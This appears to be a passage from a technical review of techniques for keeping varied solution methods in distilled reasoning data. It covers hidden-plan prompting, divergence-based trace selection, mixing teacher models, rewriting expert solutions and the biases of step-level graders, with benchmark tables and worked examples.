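A fixed list of heuristics will fit many problems badly. Gurung and colleagues instead have the model work out the options for each problem. Their method, called GROOT, works as follows for programming:

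1. The model writes a decision tree of reasonable ways to solve the problem. The main branches are different strategies, and the smaller branches are choices within a strategy.
2. It picks four paths through the tree that cover different strategies and seem likely to work, then summarises each as an approach.
3. In a separate call for each approach, it solves the original problem with the summary as a hidden instruction. It must derive the idea from the problem and not mention the instruction.
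4. A program discards responses that mention it anyway, and tests remove the programs that fail.

The prompt illustrates step 1 with the task of finding the k-th smallest number in a list. The sample tree has four main branches: sorting the whole list, keeping a small ordered store while scanning, splitting the list repeatedly around a chosen value, and searching over possible answers. Any two paths diverge at some decision, but that decision may be minor. For example, one fork in the tree is between sorting in ascending and descending order, which most people would call the same method.

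The team also adapted an existing technique, Verbalized Sampling, which prompts the model to list four approaches with an estimated probability for each. The prompt does not require the approaches to differ.

Generating the plan separately from the solution avoids much of the trade-off with temperature, because a developer can make the planning more random without making the calculations more random. Raising the planning temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 increased the number of problems GROOT solved from 146 to 169, averaged over different solving temperatures. Raising the solving temperature above 1 reduced the number solved.

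The same Qwen3 model was teacher and student, and the training set contained 1,833 problems it had solved at most twice in 64 ordinary attempts. With four attempts per problem, GROOT solved 155 of them, compared with 42 for ordinary sampling. Answer filtering therefore removed fewer hard problems, though it still removed more than 90 percent. Gurung and colleagues estimate that ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1.5 would need about 26 attempts per problem to match GROOT. They scaled down proportionally from 379 problems solved with 64 attempts, which overestimates the number needed because early attempts solve more new problems than later ones. A curve through the results for four and 64 attempts gives about 17.

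The next table shows the students' average accuracy in percent on two programming benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and OJBench. Hard problems are again those the original model solved at most twice in 64 attempts.

| Training data | Traces | Pass@1, all problems | Pass@64, all problems | Pass@1, hard problems | Pass@64, hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 21.8 | 34.3 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| Ordinary, 4 attempts | 44 | 21.4 | 34.2 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
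| Ordinary, 64 attempts, temperature 1.5 | 1,080 | 21.9 | 36.0 | 0.3 | 7.9 |
| GROOT, 4 attempts | 220 | 20.6 | 40.9 | 1.4 | 15.5 |
| Verbalized Sampling, 4 attempts | 194 | 20.9 | 42.0 | 1.8 | 17.5 |

Training on about 200 traces roughly tripled pass@64 on hard problems. Over all problems, pass@1 fell by about one point, but much of that drop seems to come from the limit on response length. The students wrote much longer responses, and on problems from the training collection, about 30 percent of their responses reached the limit of roughly 8,000 tokens, compared with 3 percent for the original model. With the limit doubled, pass@1 was 22.1 percent for the GROOT student and 22.6 percent for the Verbalized Sampling student, both slightly above the 21.5 percent of the student trained on four ordinary attempts.

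The longer responses suggest another explanation for the gains. Asking a model to derive a hidden plan may make its reasoning more thorough, whether or not the four plans differ. None of the reported comparisons gave the model the same plan four times, which would have separated this effect from the effect of using different plans. The team also did not count the methods that the trained students used.

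Students trained only on failed programs from GROOT and Verbalized Sampling still reached a pass@64 of 12.8 and 14.8 percent on hard problems, well above any student trained on ordinary correct programs. But when RRV and colleagues trained on heuristic solutions with wrong answers, reinforcement learning then gave worse results on all six benchmarks than it did without this preparation. The difficulty of the problems might explain the difference. A wrong program for a hard task can contain the right algorithm and fail one test, whereas a wrong answer to an easy word problem probably contains a basic mistake.

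The study also compared GROOT with ordinary distillation. With the longer limit, training the student on four ordinary traces per problem from a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher gave a pass@64 of 13.4 percent on hard problems. Training it on its own GROOT traces gave 20.1 percent, and training it on GROOT traces from the large teacher gave 17.8 percent. In a repeat with NVIDIA's Nemotron models, however, GROOT traces from a 120-billion-parameter teacher gave 25.7 percent, compared with 19.9 percent for the student's own. A strong teacher can evidently help, but in both model families its ordinary traces helped less than its GROOT traces.

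Reinforcement learning reduced some of these advantages. On hard problems, pass@64 rose from 15.5 to 18.0 percent for the Qwen student prepared with GROOT but fell from 17.5 to 16.0 percent for the one prepared with Verbalized Sampling. The original model reached 11.4 percent. With Nemotron, a student prepared with ordinary samples almost caught up.

The team also tried a task without right answers, planning the next passage of a novel. They scored a plan by how much it helped a model predict the passage the author wrote. After training on Verbalized Sampling plans, 4.1 percent of passages had at least one very good plan among 32, compared with 2.0 percent for the original model and 2.1 percent for ordinary sampling. The proportion with a very good plan on the first try also rose, though only from 0.3 to 0.7 percent.

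### Picking the most different traces from a pool

Developers who already have many traces per problem can select from them. Reasoning Path Divergence, the measure that Ju and colleagues designed for this, compares the steps of two solutions instead of their full texts. A model first summarises each solution in three to five steps, and an embedding model then encodes each step separately. If the shorter solution has steps a₁ to aₘ and the longer has steps b₁ to bₙ, then

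divergence = (1/m) Σᵢ minⱼ [1 − cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)]

Each step of the shorter solution is matched with the closest step of the longer one, and the divergence is the average distance over these matches. For the handshake problem, with invented distances, it might look like this:

| Step in the halving solution | Closest step in the adding solution | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Count one person's handshakes | Count the new handshakes as each person arrives | 0.2 |
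| Multiply by the number of people | Add up the counts | 0.3 |
| Halve to remove double counting | Add up the counts | 0.4 |

The divergence is 0.3. A longer version of the halving solution would contain a near copy of every step, so its divergence from the original might be only 0.03. In a real example, one solution expanded a sum of polynomial products to find its constant term, and another multiplied only the constants. The distance between the full texts was 0.015, near the middle of the range for such pairs, but their divergence was higher than that of 87 percent of pairs.

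The matching can also miss a real difference. If a long solution includes every step of a short one plus a decisive extra idea, the divergence is close to zero.

In the test on 100 problems, the pairs selected by the measure used different methods 53 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for random pairs. Simpler comparisons achieved much of that gain. The rate was 40 percent with embeddings of the full texts, 44 percent when a model was asked to choose the most different pair, and 48 percent with embeddings of the whole summaries. Step-by-step matching therefore added only five problems out of 100 over the summary embeddings.

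Ju and colleagues used the measure to choose both the problems and the solutions for a training set. They scored each problem by its most unusual solution's average divergence from the others and kept the 100 problems with the highest scores. For each problem, they started with the most unusual solution and added the two that differed most from those already chosen. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on the resulting 300 traces.

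This raised pass@16 by an average of 2.80 points across three mathematics benchmarks, compared with training on 300 random problems with one solution each. Pass@1 was similar overall. The largest gain was 4.99 points on AIME 2024, or about 1.5 of its 30 problems.

Tests on the hardest MATH problems show where the gain came from. Accuracy is in percent, and every student trained on 300 traces.

| Problems | Solutions to each | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
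|---|---|---|---|
| 300 random | 1 random | 49.3 | 77.4 |
| 100 random | 3 random | 49.1 | 77.2 |
| 100 random | 3 selected by divergence | 50.9 | 77.4 |
| 100 selected by divergence | 3 random | 49.8 | 78.4 |
| 100 selected by divergence | 3 selected by divergence | 52.6 | 79.3 |

Three random solutions per problem were no better than one, which makes sense if most problems in the pool had only one solution method. Choosing the problems mattered more for pass@16 than choosing the solutions. The students with one solution per problem never trained on specially chosen problems, so the headline gain of 2.80 points combines the effects of more solutions and different problems. The differences are also small, since 1.9 points on this benchmark is two or three problems out of 134.

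With the total fixed at 300 traces, pass@16 peaked at three solutions per problem and declined slightly with four and five, which left fewer problems in the set. After a round of reinforcement learning, the student trained on selected traces was ahead at both pass@1 and pass@16 on all three benchmarks. On the hardest MATH problems, it led by 4.5 points at pass@1 and 3.0 points at pass@16.

On problems the student model solved 2 to 12 times out of 16, training on the selected data made its correct solutions slightly more varied, by Ju and colleagues' own measure, than training on one solution per problem. On problems it solved more often, its correct solutions became less varied. The team sees this as a useful adjustment to difficulty. If that student later generated solutions for the next dataset, however, it would supply fewer alternatives for easy problems.

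### Labelling strategies within a trace

*NaturalThoughts* selects reasoning traces by the variety of strategies within each one. Li and colleagues collected DeepSeek-R1's traces for questions from many fields and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model label the strategies in each, such as checking a result, backtracking or exploring an alternative. A few strategies were very common and many were rare. The team then downsampled traces with four or fewer different strategies, traces with more than eight, which may ramble, and traces with many steps but few different strategies.

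The table compares this selection with random choice. It gives average pass@1 in percent over four benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge.

| Student | Traces | Random choice | Selected for varied strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10,000 | 46.4 | 47.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100,000 | 50.3 | 51.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 500,000 | 53.5 | 54.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 | 52.9 | 53.6 |
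| Qwen2.5-7B | 100,000 | 54.7 | 54.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 500,000 | 57.3 | 57.5 |

Selection raised the Llama student's score by about one point and the Qwen student's by less. For Llama with 10,000 traces, favouring longer traces worked about as well. Li and colleagues conclude that varied reasoning matters more than varied questions, but their labels describe habits of thought, not solution methods. A trace that halves a product, expresses doubt about the result, checks it with a small case and starts again would get several labels for one method. They also reported only pass@1, so the experiment doesn't show whether the students' coverage changed.

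In another test, sampling questions equally from every broad topic lowered the Llama student's average benchmark score from 46.4 to 42.4 percent. An equal split includes more questions from fields such as literature and law, but much of the benchmark material is mathematics and science. A developer who wants to preserve rare cases but judges the data by these benchmarks alone would therefore go back to the common topics.

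### Costs and weaknesses

The heuristic prompts require by far the most computation of these techniques. With 64 heuristics and 128 candidates for each, one problem takes 8,192 attempts, or about 60 million for the whole GSM8K training set. That is feasible for short grade-school solutions from a 3-billion-parameter model, but not for long traces from a large one. GROOT and Verbalized Sampling add one planning call for every four solutions, and Gurung and colleagues estimate that this takes about 1.25 times the usual computation. Doubling the number of ordinary samples did not close the gap with these methods.

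Selection requires an existing pool of traces. Reasoning Path Divergence takes about 1.7 seconds to process each solution. At that rate, the 7.5 million traces in Nemotron-Math would take roughly 146 days, although a developer could split the work over many machines.

Forcing a method also has risks. The heuristic prompts tell the model to announce what it is doing, which makes the solutions stilted, and a heuristic may not suit the problem. GROOT's hidden plans avoid the announcements but make the model write as if it had discovered an idea that the plan gave it. A sound derivation could supply the missing reasons for a choice, which Nguyen and colleagues found very important, but an unsound one teaches the student to justify an arbitrary choice with confidence.

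Answer filtering still leaves fewer examples of the methods that the teacher often gets wrong. Keeping the best candidate for each method, as RRV and colleagues did, preserves these methods better than pooling all the traces, provided that at least one candidate for the method is correct.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from student models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and most of it involves mathematics with checkable answers. Larger teachers can probably carry out more of the methods they list. But prompting for several methods does not help with those the teacher still does not generate. When Yang and colleagues asked four much stronger models for several strategies, the models together missed 42 of the 217 human methods.

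## Mixing traces from different models and from human experts

A method that one teacher model never uses may be common in another model's traces or in people's solutions. Mixing sources can therefore add methods to a dataset, but it helps less when the sources lack the same ones.

### What a second source adds

Suppose a set of problems has 100 known methods, and two teachers each miss 30 of them. If the gaps are unrelated, the second teacher misses 30 percent of the 30 that the first one misses. Both then miss nine, and together they supply 91. If the teachers learned from similar data, the second might miss 24 of the same 30, and together they would supply only 76. In general,

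share missing from both = share A misses × share of those that B also misses

Different models miss many of the same methods. In the comparison with Art of Problem Solving, 42 of the 217 human methods were missed by all four models. If the models' gaps had been unrelated, the number would have been about six. One likely reason for the overlap is that the models have similar training data. Another is that some methods are hard for any model to find or carry out.

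Mixing can also make a rare method less likely to appear when the number of traces is fixed. Suppose one teacher uses a method in 10 percent of its traces and another never uses it. Sixteen traces from the first teacher have an 81 percent chance of including the method at least once, but eight traces from each teacher have only a 57 percent chance.

### Combining several teachers

The simplest way to combine teachers is to have each write complete traces and keep the best one for each problem. Yun, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Long-CoT Reasoning through Collaborative Stepwise Multi-Teacher Decoding*, compared this with building each trace from several teachers' steps. Their teachers were QwQ-32B, a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus. The step-by-step procedure works as follows:

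1. Each teacher writes a possible next step for every unfinished trace.
2. A scoring model, also QwQ-32B, calculates how probable the correct answer is after each of these steps.
3. The four highest-scoring unfinished traces go on to the next round, until the reasoning is complete.

Keeping four traces gives a trace that starts poorly some chance to recover. As a control, the team replaced the three teachers with QwQ-32B sampled at three temperatures. All the students trained on solutions to the same 817 mathematics problems. The table shows their pass@1 on AIME 2024 in percent.

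| Traces | Teachers | 7B student | 14B student | 32B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best complete trace | One, three temperatures | 55.8 | 72.5 | 74.2 |
| Best complete trace | Three models | 56.6 | 68.1 | 75.0 |
| Built step by step | One, three temperatures | 58.5 | 73.7 | 75.8 |
| Built step by step | Three models | 60.8 | 74.8 | 79.6 |

Choosing among complete traces from different teacher models did not consistently improve on using one teacher. But combining steps from the teachers' traces helped student models of every size, and the largest student outperformed all three teachers.

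This evidence concerns accuracy, and the procedure may do little to preserve rare methods. The score favours steps that make the answer easy for QwQ-32B to predict, which could put unusual approaches at a disadvantage. The two Qwen-based teachers also supplied most of the early steps, which usually determine the method, while Phi's steps mostly came near the end. A method that only Phi would have started with therefore probably had little chance of being selected.

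Cui, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *The Whole Is Greater Than the Sum of Its Parts*, kept every teacher's trace but gave the traces different weights in training. For each problem, a trace from one of four teachers receives

score = β₁ × usefulness + β₂ × agreement − β₃ × difficulty

and its weight is e^(score/τ) divided by the sum of that quantity over the four traces. Usefulness measures how much the trace raises the student's probability of the correct answer, especially at words such as "therefore". Agreement is the trace's similarity to the other teachers' traces, as the student represents them internally. Difficulty is the student's average loss on the trace. The constants β₁, β₂, β₃ and τ are the developer's choice.

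With these weights, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student's score rose from 77.2 to 82.7 percent on a 500-problem subset of MATH. Training a separate student on each teacher and averaging the students' parameters gave 81.6 percent. In a smaller student, leaving out agreement lowered mathematics results by 4.6 percent, and leaving out difficulty lowered them by 2.8 percent.

The agreement score is meant to filter out invented reasoning, but it also penalises a correct method that only one teacher uses. Suppose three teachers solve the handshake problem by halving and one by adding. All four traces are equally useful, but the adding trace agrees less with the others and is less familiar to the student. Cui and colleagues standardise each score across the teachers, so a small raw difference can affect the weights as much as a large one. If the three halving traces have the same scores and all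 the constants are 1, the adding trace receives less than 1 percent of the weight, compared with 25 percent under equal weighting.

In *Beyond the Best Teacher*, Lu, Chen and Tang (2026) tried to create teachers with different strengths. They used reinforcement learning to train four teachers one after another, each starting from the same 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The first trained on all the problems. Before training each later teacher, they removed every problem that an earlier one solved more than half the time. For comparison, they split the problems at random into four parts and trained one teacher on each.

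When every teacher made eight attempts at each test problem, the successive teachers together solved 59.3 percent of the problems and the teachers trained on random splits solved 52.7 percent, averaged over three families of competitions. The gap was larger on AIME problems, at 47.8 to 33.3 percent. More training may explain some of the gap, since the first successive teacher trained on all the problems and each of the random-split teachers trained on only a quarter.

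Combining these strengths in a single student was harder. Lu and colleagues had the student write its own solutions and trained it towards the token probabilities of the teachers that could reliably solve each problem. With a weighted average of those teachers, the student scored 16.0 percent over seven mathematics tests, slightly below the best single teacher's 16.4. They then added a term for tokens to which the strongest teacher on a problem gave a much higher probability than the others did, and the score rose to 16.7. Choosing the best teacher separately for each test would give 17.7, so the student closed about a quarter of the gap between that score and the best single teacher's.

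Lu and colleagues say they aim to cover different ways of solving problems, but they measure which problems get solved. Once one teacher reliably solves a handshake problem by halving, for example, that problem leaves the training set, so later teachers are not trained to find another method for it.

### Mixing a teacher with its student

A student learns easily from its own traces, but a teacher's traces can contain something new. *Learning What to Imitate* (2026) combines the two at every token. It builds on the observation that teachers' traces often differ from a student's predictions where the student is already confident. Many of these differences involve spaces, line breaks, digits or mathematical symbols, so imitating the teacher there mostly changes how a solution is written.

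The researchers tried two ways to mix the probabilities:

straight mix = (1 − α) × student + α × teacher

geometric mix ∝ student^(1−α) × teacher^α

The teacher's influence α grows with the student's uncertainty h, which runs from 0 when the student is certain to 1 when its most likely tokens are equally probable. During trace generation, α equals h^(1/4).

The experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter student, with one trace for each MATH training problem. The table gives AIME 2024 results in percent, with standard deviations over three runs.

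| Source of the traces | Average accuracy | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 11.06 ± 0.63 | 41.67 ± 2.35 |
| Teacher | 8.70 ± 0.42 | 46.67 ± 5.09 |
| Straight mix | 10.57 ± 0.66 | 43.34 ± 9.43 |
| Geometric mix | 11.54 ± 0.55 | 50.00 ± 0.00 |

The teacher's traces gave lower accuracy than the student's own but higher pass@64, as expected if they introduced solutions that the student rarely sampled. The geometric mix did best on both measures. But the five-point gap in pass@64 between teacher and student traces is only one and a half of the 30 problems, about the spread between runs. The teacher's traces also had higher pass@64 on three other mathematics tests, but by about one point at most.

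A rule that gives more weight to a confident student can also preserve the student's narrow range of methods. Suppose the student opens the handshake problem with halving 99.9 percent of the time, while the teacher chooses halving and adding equally often. If these are the only options, α is about 0.33. The straight mix then opens with adding 16 percent of the time. The geometric mix, which did best on AIME, would do so only 0.9 percent of the time, almost removing the teacher's second method.

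### Rewriting experts' solutions

Human experts can supply methods that all the models miss, and their solutions add fresh data, which slows the loss of rare methods over repeated rounds of training. But student models often learn poorly from human solutions as written, because experts leave out steps that a human reader can fill in, and a model that imitates them learns to skip those steps too.

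In *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026) had the student model rewrite the human solutions first. Given a problem and its solution, the model wrote out every step as though solving the problem for the first time. They prompted it to use the human's method without citing the solution or taking results from it.

A model that can see the solution may still jump to the next known result without justifying it. To discourage this, the team compared the student with two copies of the original model. One copy sees the full human solution, and the other sees only a list of its intermediate results and the final answer. The training loss is

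loss = D(student, copy with solution) − γ × D(student, copy with results only)

where D measures how far apart two sets of token probabilities are and γ is 0.1. Training pulls the student towards the copy that has the reasoning and pushes it gently away from the one that has to guess how the results connect.

Mendes and colleagues applied this to 417 old AIME problems, each of which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed 32 times. The table compares the results, in percent, with those of reinforcement learning on the same problems. The AIME columns combine the 2024 and 2025 competitions, and the other two tests contain harder problems.

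| Training | AIME pass@1 | AIME pass@128 | BeyondAIME pass@128 | IMO-AnswerBench pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8 | 51.7 | 41.0 | 33.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 9.0 | 53.3 | 40.0 | 32.8 |
| Rewritten human solutions | 8.8 | 63.3 | 46.0 | 37.8 |

The student became slightly less accurate on a single attempt at AIME problems but could solve about seven more of the 60 problems with 128 attempts at each. Training directly on the human solutions made the student worse, as did training on explanations it had written from the final answer alone. The gain therefore seems to depend on both the content of the human solutions and the rewriting.

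It is less certain that the rewriting preserves the expert's method. The team prompted the model to keep it, but the evaluation measures correct answers, which a student can reach by other methods. For the AIME problems, the team joined all the posted solutions to each problem into a single hint and trained on one rewritten trace per problem. If people had posted three methods for a problem, the model could follow the most familiar one or blend them, and the dataset would not keep all three as separate solutions.

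The expert's method is more likely to survive in a second dataset, which contains 669 olympiad problems, each with a single expert proof. Mendes and colleagues used it to train two Qwen3 reasoning models. The student proposes each token without seeing the proof. If a copy of the student that has seen the proof gives that token a probability of at least 0.8, the token stays, and otherwise the copy replaces it with its own. The copy will therefore usually bring the student back when it starts on a different approach from the expert's. Mendes and colleagues kept only the first 256 tokens of each trace, which they judged long enough to include the approach, so the student learned how to begin an expert's proof but not how to finish it.

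### Teachers that suit a student

Adding a stronger teacher to the mix does not always help. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained five students on traces from each of 11 teachers, using the same 5,000 problems. DeepSeek-R1 scored 91 percent on their mathematics tests and QwQ-32B scored 85, but four of the five students did better when trained on QwQ-32B's traces. Guha and colleagues also found QwQ-32B to be a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1 when they were building OpenThoughts3.

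To predict which traces will suit a student, Yang, Lai and colleagues compute

rank–surprisal ratio = sum of token ranks / sum of −log p

Here p is the student's probability for a token, and the rank is 1 for its most likely token, 2 for the next and so on. A lower ratio is better. If every token in a trace has a probability of 0.9 and ranks first, the ratio is 9.5, because the student has little to learn from the trace. If every token has a probability of 0.001 and ranks 50th, the ratio is 7.2, because the trace is too unfamiliar. If every token has a probability of 0.1 and ranks second, the ratio is only 0.9. Across teachers, the ratio's rank correlation with students' results averaged 0.86 in absolute value. Such a measure might favour a neglected method that is already the student's second choice, whereas the difficulty penalty in Cui and colleagues' score counts against it.

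Students can also differ in which style of reasoning they learn best from. Lei, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Diverse Reasoning Paths with Routing and Collaboration*, prompted one teacher, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, to reason in six styles, including pseudocode and working backwards. A small network then learned which traces to send to each of two students. Averaged over three tests, this routing made no difference to a Mistral student's score but raised a Gemma student's from 61.2 to 69.6 percent. Most of that gain came from a test with three possible answers. The Gemma student trained without routing scored 30 percent on it, which is worse than guessing, so that training run may have failed.

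### Traces that keep changing direction

Variety within a trace can be harmful. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, collected correct traces from DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b for the same 500,000 or so mathematics problems. All four student models did better when trained on gpt-oss-120b's traces. According to labels assigned by a model, 33 percent of the steps in DeepSeek-R1's traces proposed a new idea, compared with 23 percent in gpt-oss-120b's. DeepSeek-R1 was also more likely to follow one proposal with another before working anything out.

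The researchers then ranked DeepSeek-R1's traces by how many of their steps contained words such as "perhaps" or "alternatively". A Qwen3 student averaged 59.6 percent after training on the half with the fewest such steps, 56.2 percent after the half with the most, and 57.4 percent after the full set. When the researchers removed the longest traces instead, results got worse, so length does not explain the gain.

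This finding is about branching within one trace, not the number of methods across a problem's traces. For example, a dataset with one trace that solves the problem directly by halving and another that solves it directly by adding has two methods but almost no branching. However, a filter based on the word "alternatively" could discard traces that finish one solution and then show another. Li, Xi and colleagues also measured average accuracy, so they could have missed a loss of coverage.

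Their result about teachers conflicts with that of Yang, Lai and colleagues, who found DeepSeek-R1's traces better than gpt-oss-120b's for all five students. Two students appear in both studies. The table gives their average accuracy in percent on partly overlapping sets of benchmarks.

| Student | Problems | DeepSeek-R1's traces | gpt-oss-120b's traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5,000 | 47.3 | 40.7 |
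| Qwen2.5-7B | About 500,000 | 49.5 | 54.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5,000 | 28.1 | 15.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | About 500,000 | 29.5 | 50.5 |

The amount of data may explain the conflict. In both studies, the gpt-oss models' traces were harder for students to predict, and an unfamiliar style could hurt students trained on 5,000 examples but not those trained on 500,000. Other differences between the experiments could also be responsible. Either way, a developer who chooses teachers based on a small trial may reject one that would have helped at full scale.

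### More varied questions

The strongest evidence against mixing many sources is about where the questions come from, not the methods used in the answers. Guha and colleagues tested 27 sources of programming questions, 21 of mathematics and 14 of science, training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student on 31,600 examples each time. Taking questions from the best one or two sources gave better results than taking them from the best eight or 16.

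But the sources differed greatly in quality. Students' average on the mathematics tests ranged from 58.8 percent with the best source of mathematics questions to 38.6 percent with the worst. A mix of 16 of the 21 sources will include some poor ones, and with a fixed number of examples, their questions take the place of better ones. The result is good evidence that variety did not make up for weaker questions. It does not show whether variety would help if all the sources were equally good, and a single large source can itself be varied.

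Guha and colleagues also tried many ways of filtering answers, and none improved results significantly. That finding is about correctness, not variety, and it may not hold for other tasks. When Lei and colleagues stopped removing traces with wrong answers or faulty reasoning, their Mistral student's average score on tests of science questions, logical inference and dates fell from 69.8 to 65.7 percent.

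The comparison by Yu and colleagues also concerns questions. In it, 500 problems with many attempts each worked about as well as 16,000 with few. Both sets came from a single mathematics collection, so the smaller one was a random sample of the same kinds of problem. It would contain plenty of the common kinds, but would have a 61 percent chance of missing a kind that makes up one in a thousand problems. The larger set would contain about 16 examples of that kind.

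Yu and colleagues also trained students only on problems the students could already solve at least seven times out of eight, and accuracy on other problems still rose. A rise in average accuracy after mixing sources is therefore weak evidence that the student has learned any new methods.

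## Step labels and rare cases in specialist fields

An expert or a second teacher may contribute a method, but it is lost again if the grader that checks the data rejects it. Developers train graders on step labels, and they often have a model produce these labels because expert labels are expensive.

### How a model labels steps

To label a step, a developer cuts the solution off after that step and has a model write K continuations from there. A program compares each continuation's final answer with the known answer. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, describe two ways to turn the results into a label:

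fraction label = (continuations that reach the right answer) / K

any-success label = 1 if at least one continuation reaches it, otherwise 0

Both labels measure whether a particular model can reach the answer from the step, not whether the step is valid.

In the handshake problem with five couples, a solution could start by counting all 45 handshakes, as if partners shook hands too, and subtract the five between partners at the end. That first step is valid. But if the model that writes the continuations had little training on this approach, it might usually stop at 45 and reach the correct answer of 40 only 5 percent of the time. The chance that eight continuations all fail would then be 0.95⁸, or 66 percent, and if they do, both labels for the step are zero.

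The next table compares this step with two others, using invented success rates and eight continuations.

| Step | Success rate | Average fraction label | Chance that the any-success label is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and familiar | 80% | 0.80 | practically 100% |
| Valid but unusual | 5% | 0.05 | 34% |
| Wrong, but the model often notices and fixes it | 50% | 0.50 | 99.6% |

Under either rule, the wrong step gets a better label than the unusual valid one.

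More continuations would make the any-success label more likely to accept the unusual step, but they would take much more computing time. In *Beyond the First Error* (2025), running eight continuations for each of nearly a million steps took about 23,040 hours on A100 graphics processors. The unusual step needs 59 continuations for a 95 percent chance of at least one success, and running that many for every step would take about 170,000 hours at the same rate. The fraction label would stay near 0.05 however many continuations the developer ran.

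Extra continuations also give wrong steps more chances to pass. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) found that, in problems that combine text and images, steps with very few successes are often wrong steps whose errors were corrected later, and that labelling them correct harms training. A developer who discards these steps will also discard unusual valid ones, because both kinds can have one success in eight continuations. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) proposes training graders on the number of successes instead of treating 1/8 as the exact success rate. This accounts for chance in the sampling, but not for a model's inability to use the method.

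### How good the labels are

Xie and colleagues compared any-success labels with the human labels in PRM800K, a public collection of labelled steps in mathematics. They used seven Qwen models to write the continuations, and the resulting labels matched the human ones only 61 to 67 percent of the time. Agreement was slightly lower with a general model of 32 billion parameters than with a mathematics model of 1.5 billion. A stronger model does not necessarily produce better labels, because better models correct more of the wrong steps they are given.

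Their first remedy uses another model to check each successful continuation and discount those that reached the answer by correcting the step being labeled. This raised agreement to between 67 and 71 percent, but it does not help with valid steps whose continuations fail. For those, Xie and colleagues train a grader, replace any label that differs strongly from the grader's score, and train again. An unusual step then gets a better label only if the grader already rates it highly.

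The results suggest that the two remedies mostly help the grader find mistakes in flawed solutions and do less to stop it from rejecting correct ones. The grader found the first mistake in 35.8 percent of flawed olympiad solutions, up from 12.6 percent. It accepted 60.5 percent of correct olympiad solutions, barely up from 60.1 percent, though on a second set of hard problems that share rose from 54.6 to 61.9 percent.

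Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, looked at where the errors fall. They had four models label steps in 3,400 solutions that people had already checked. Valid steps with a "wrong" label were concentrated on problems that the labelling model rarely solved. For steps shortly before the first apparent error, they therefore use

corrected label = fraction label / (model's success rate on the whole problem)

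with a maximum of 1. If the model solves a problem 10 percent of the time and succeeds from some step 5 percent of the time, the label averages about 0.5 instead of 0.05. But a step from which all eight continuations fail still gets zero. The correction also does little for an unusual method on an easy problem: if the model solves the problem 80 percent of the time by its usual method, 0.05 only becomes 0.06. And Ding, Shi and colleagues label steps only on problems where the model's success rate is above a threshold, so the hardest problems drop out of the grader's training data altogether.

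All these labels need a known answer, which a developer in a specialist field may not have. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) train a grader without known answers. They place a plus or minus sign after each step, read the probability that a language model gives each sign, and train the grader to pick the most plausible position for the first error. The grader found first errors up to 15 percentage points more accurately than the same language model did when it judged solutions one at a time. An unfamiliar method may well look implausible to the language model too, but they did not test for this.

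### Do graders reject unusual solutions?

No published test appears to have collected valid but uncommon solutions and measured how often graders reject them. The closest is a small part of *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025), which has 165 cases where the grader is given an alternative correct solution to a problem. The 14 graders averaged 95.3 points out of 100, and people scored 96.2. Math-Shepherd, a grader trained on continuation labels, scored lowest at 86.1.

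This result is less reassuring than it looks because a Qwen model wrote the alternative solutions and nobody selected them for being uncommon, so many of them may use common methods. This part of the test also contains no wrong steps, so a grader that approves every step gets full marks. One grader scored 99.8 here but identified only 13 percent of wrong steps in a wider comparison.

There is better evidence that graders reject correct solutions to hard problems. Xie and colleagues report how often various graders accept a fully correct solution.

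| Grader | Grade-school problems (GSM8K) | Olympiad problems (OlympiadBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 91.7% | 71.1% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 99.0% | 43.1% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 98.4% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 96.4% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, prompted to grade | 96.9% | 92.6% |

The first three models were trained only on continuation labels. The fourth was trained on continuation labels that its developers had filtered further, and the last is a general model, so the drop on olympiad problems is not inevitable. Solution length may explain part of the drop, since a grader that wrongly flags 5 percent of valid steps would accept only about 60 percent of correct ten-step solutions if its errors were independent. Filtering with any of the first three would remove correct traces for hard problems, in addition to those that answer filtering already removes. The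 table does not directly measure the effect on rare methods.

Graders that compare a solution with a reference have a more obvious bias. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), annotators marked traces out of ten before penalties. Three points were for the right answer, and the rest came from

process score = 7 × (standard steps covered) / (all standard steps)

If the standard solution to the handshake problem halves a product, a flawless solution that adds up the handshakes person by person might cover none of its steps and score 3. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena evaluation platform, a model writes marking schemes from official solutions and is told to include an alternative method only if the official solution mentions it. A grading prompt in *QED-Nano* (2026) instead allows other techniques and treats the reference solution as one of several sufficient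 proofs.

Grading without a reference also works poorly. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that a model with neither a reference nor a marking scheme overscored poor proofs by 1.7 points on average. The paper also describes a valid coordinate proof that lost most of its marks because the grader treated everything after one mislabeled point as unproven.

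According to *CoLD* (2025), graders also give longer steps higher scores, even when the reasoning is no better. A symmetry argument that replaces a page of calculation with one line could therefore score lower just because it is shorter.

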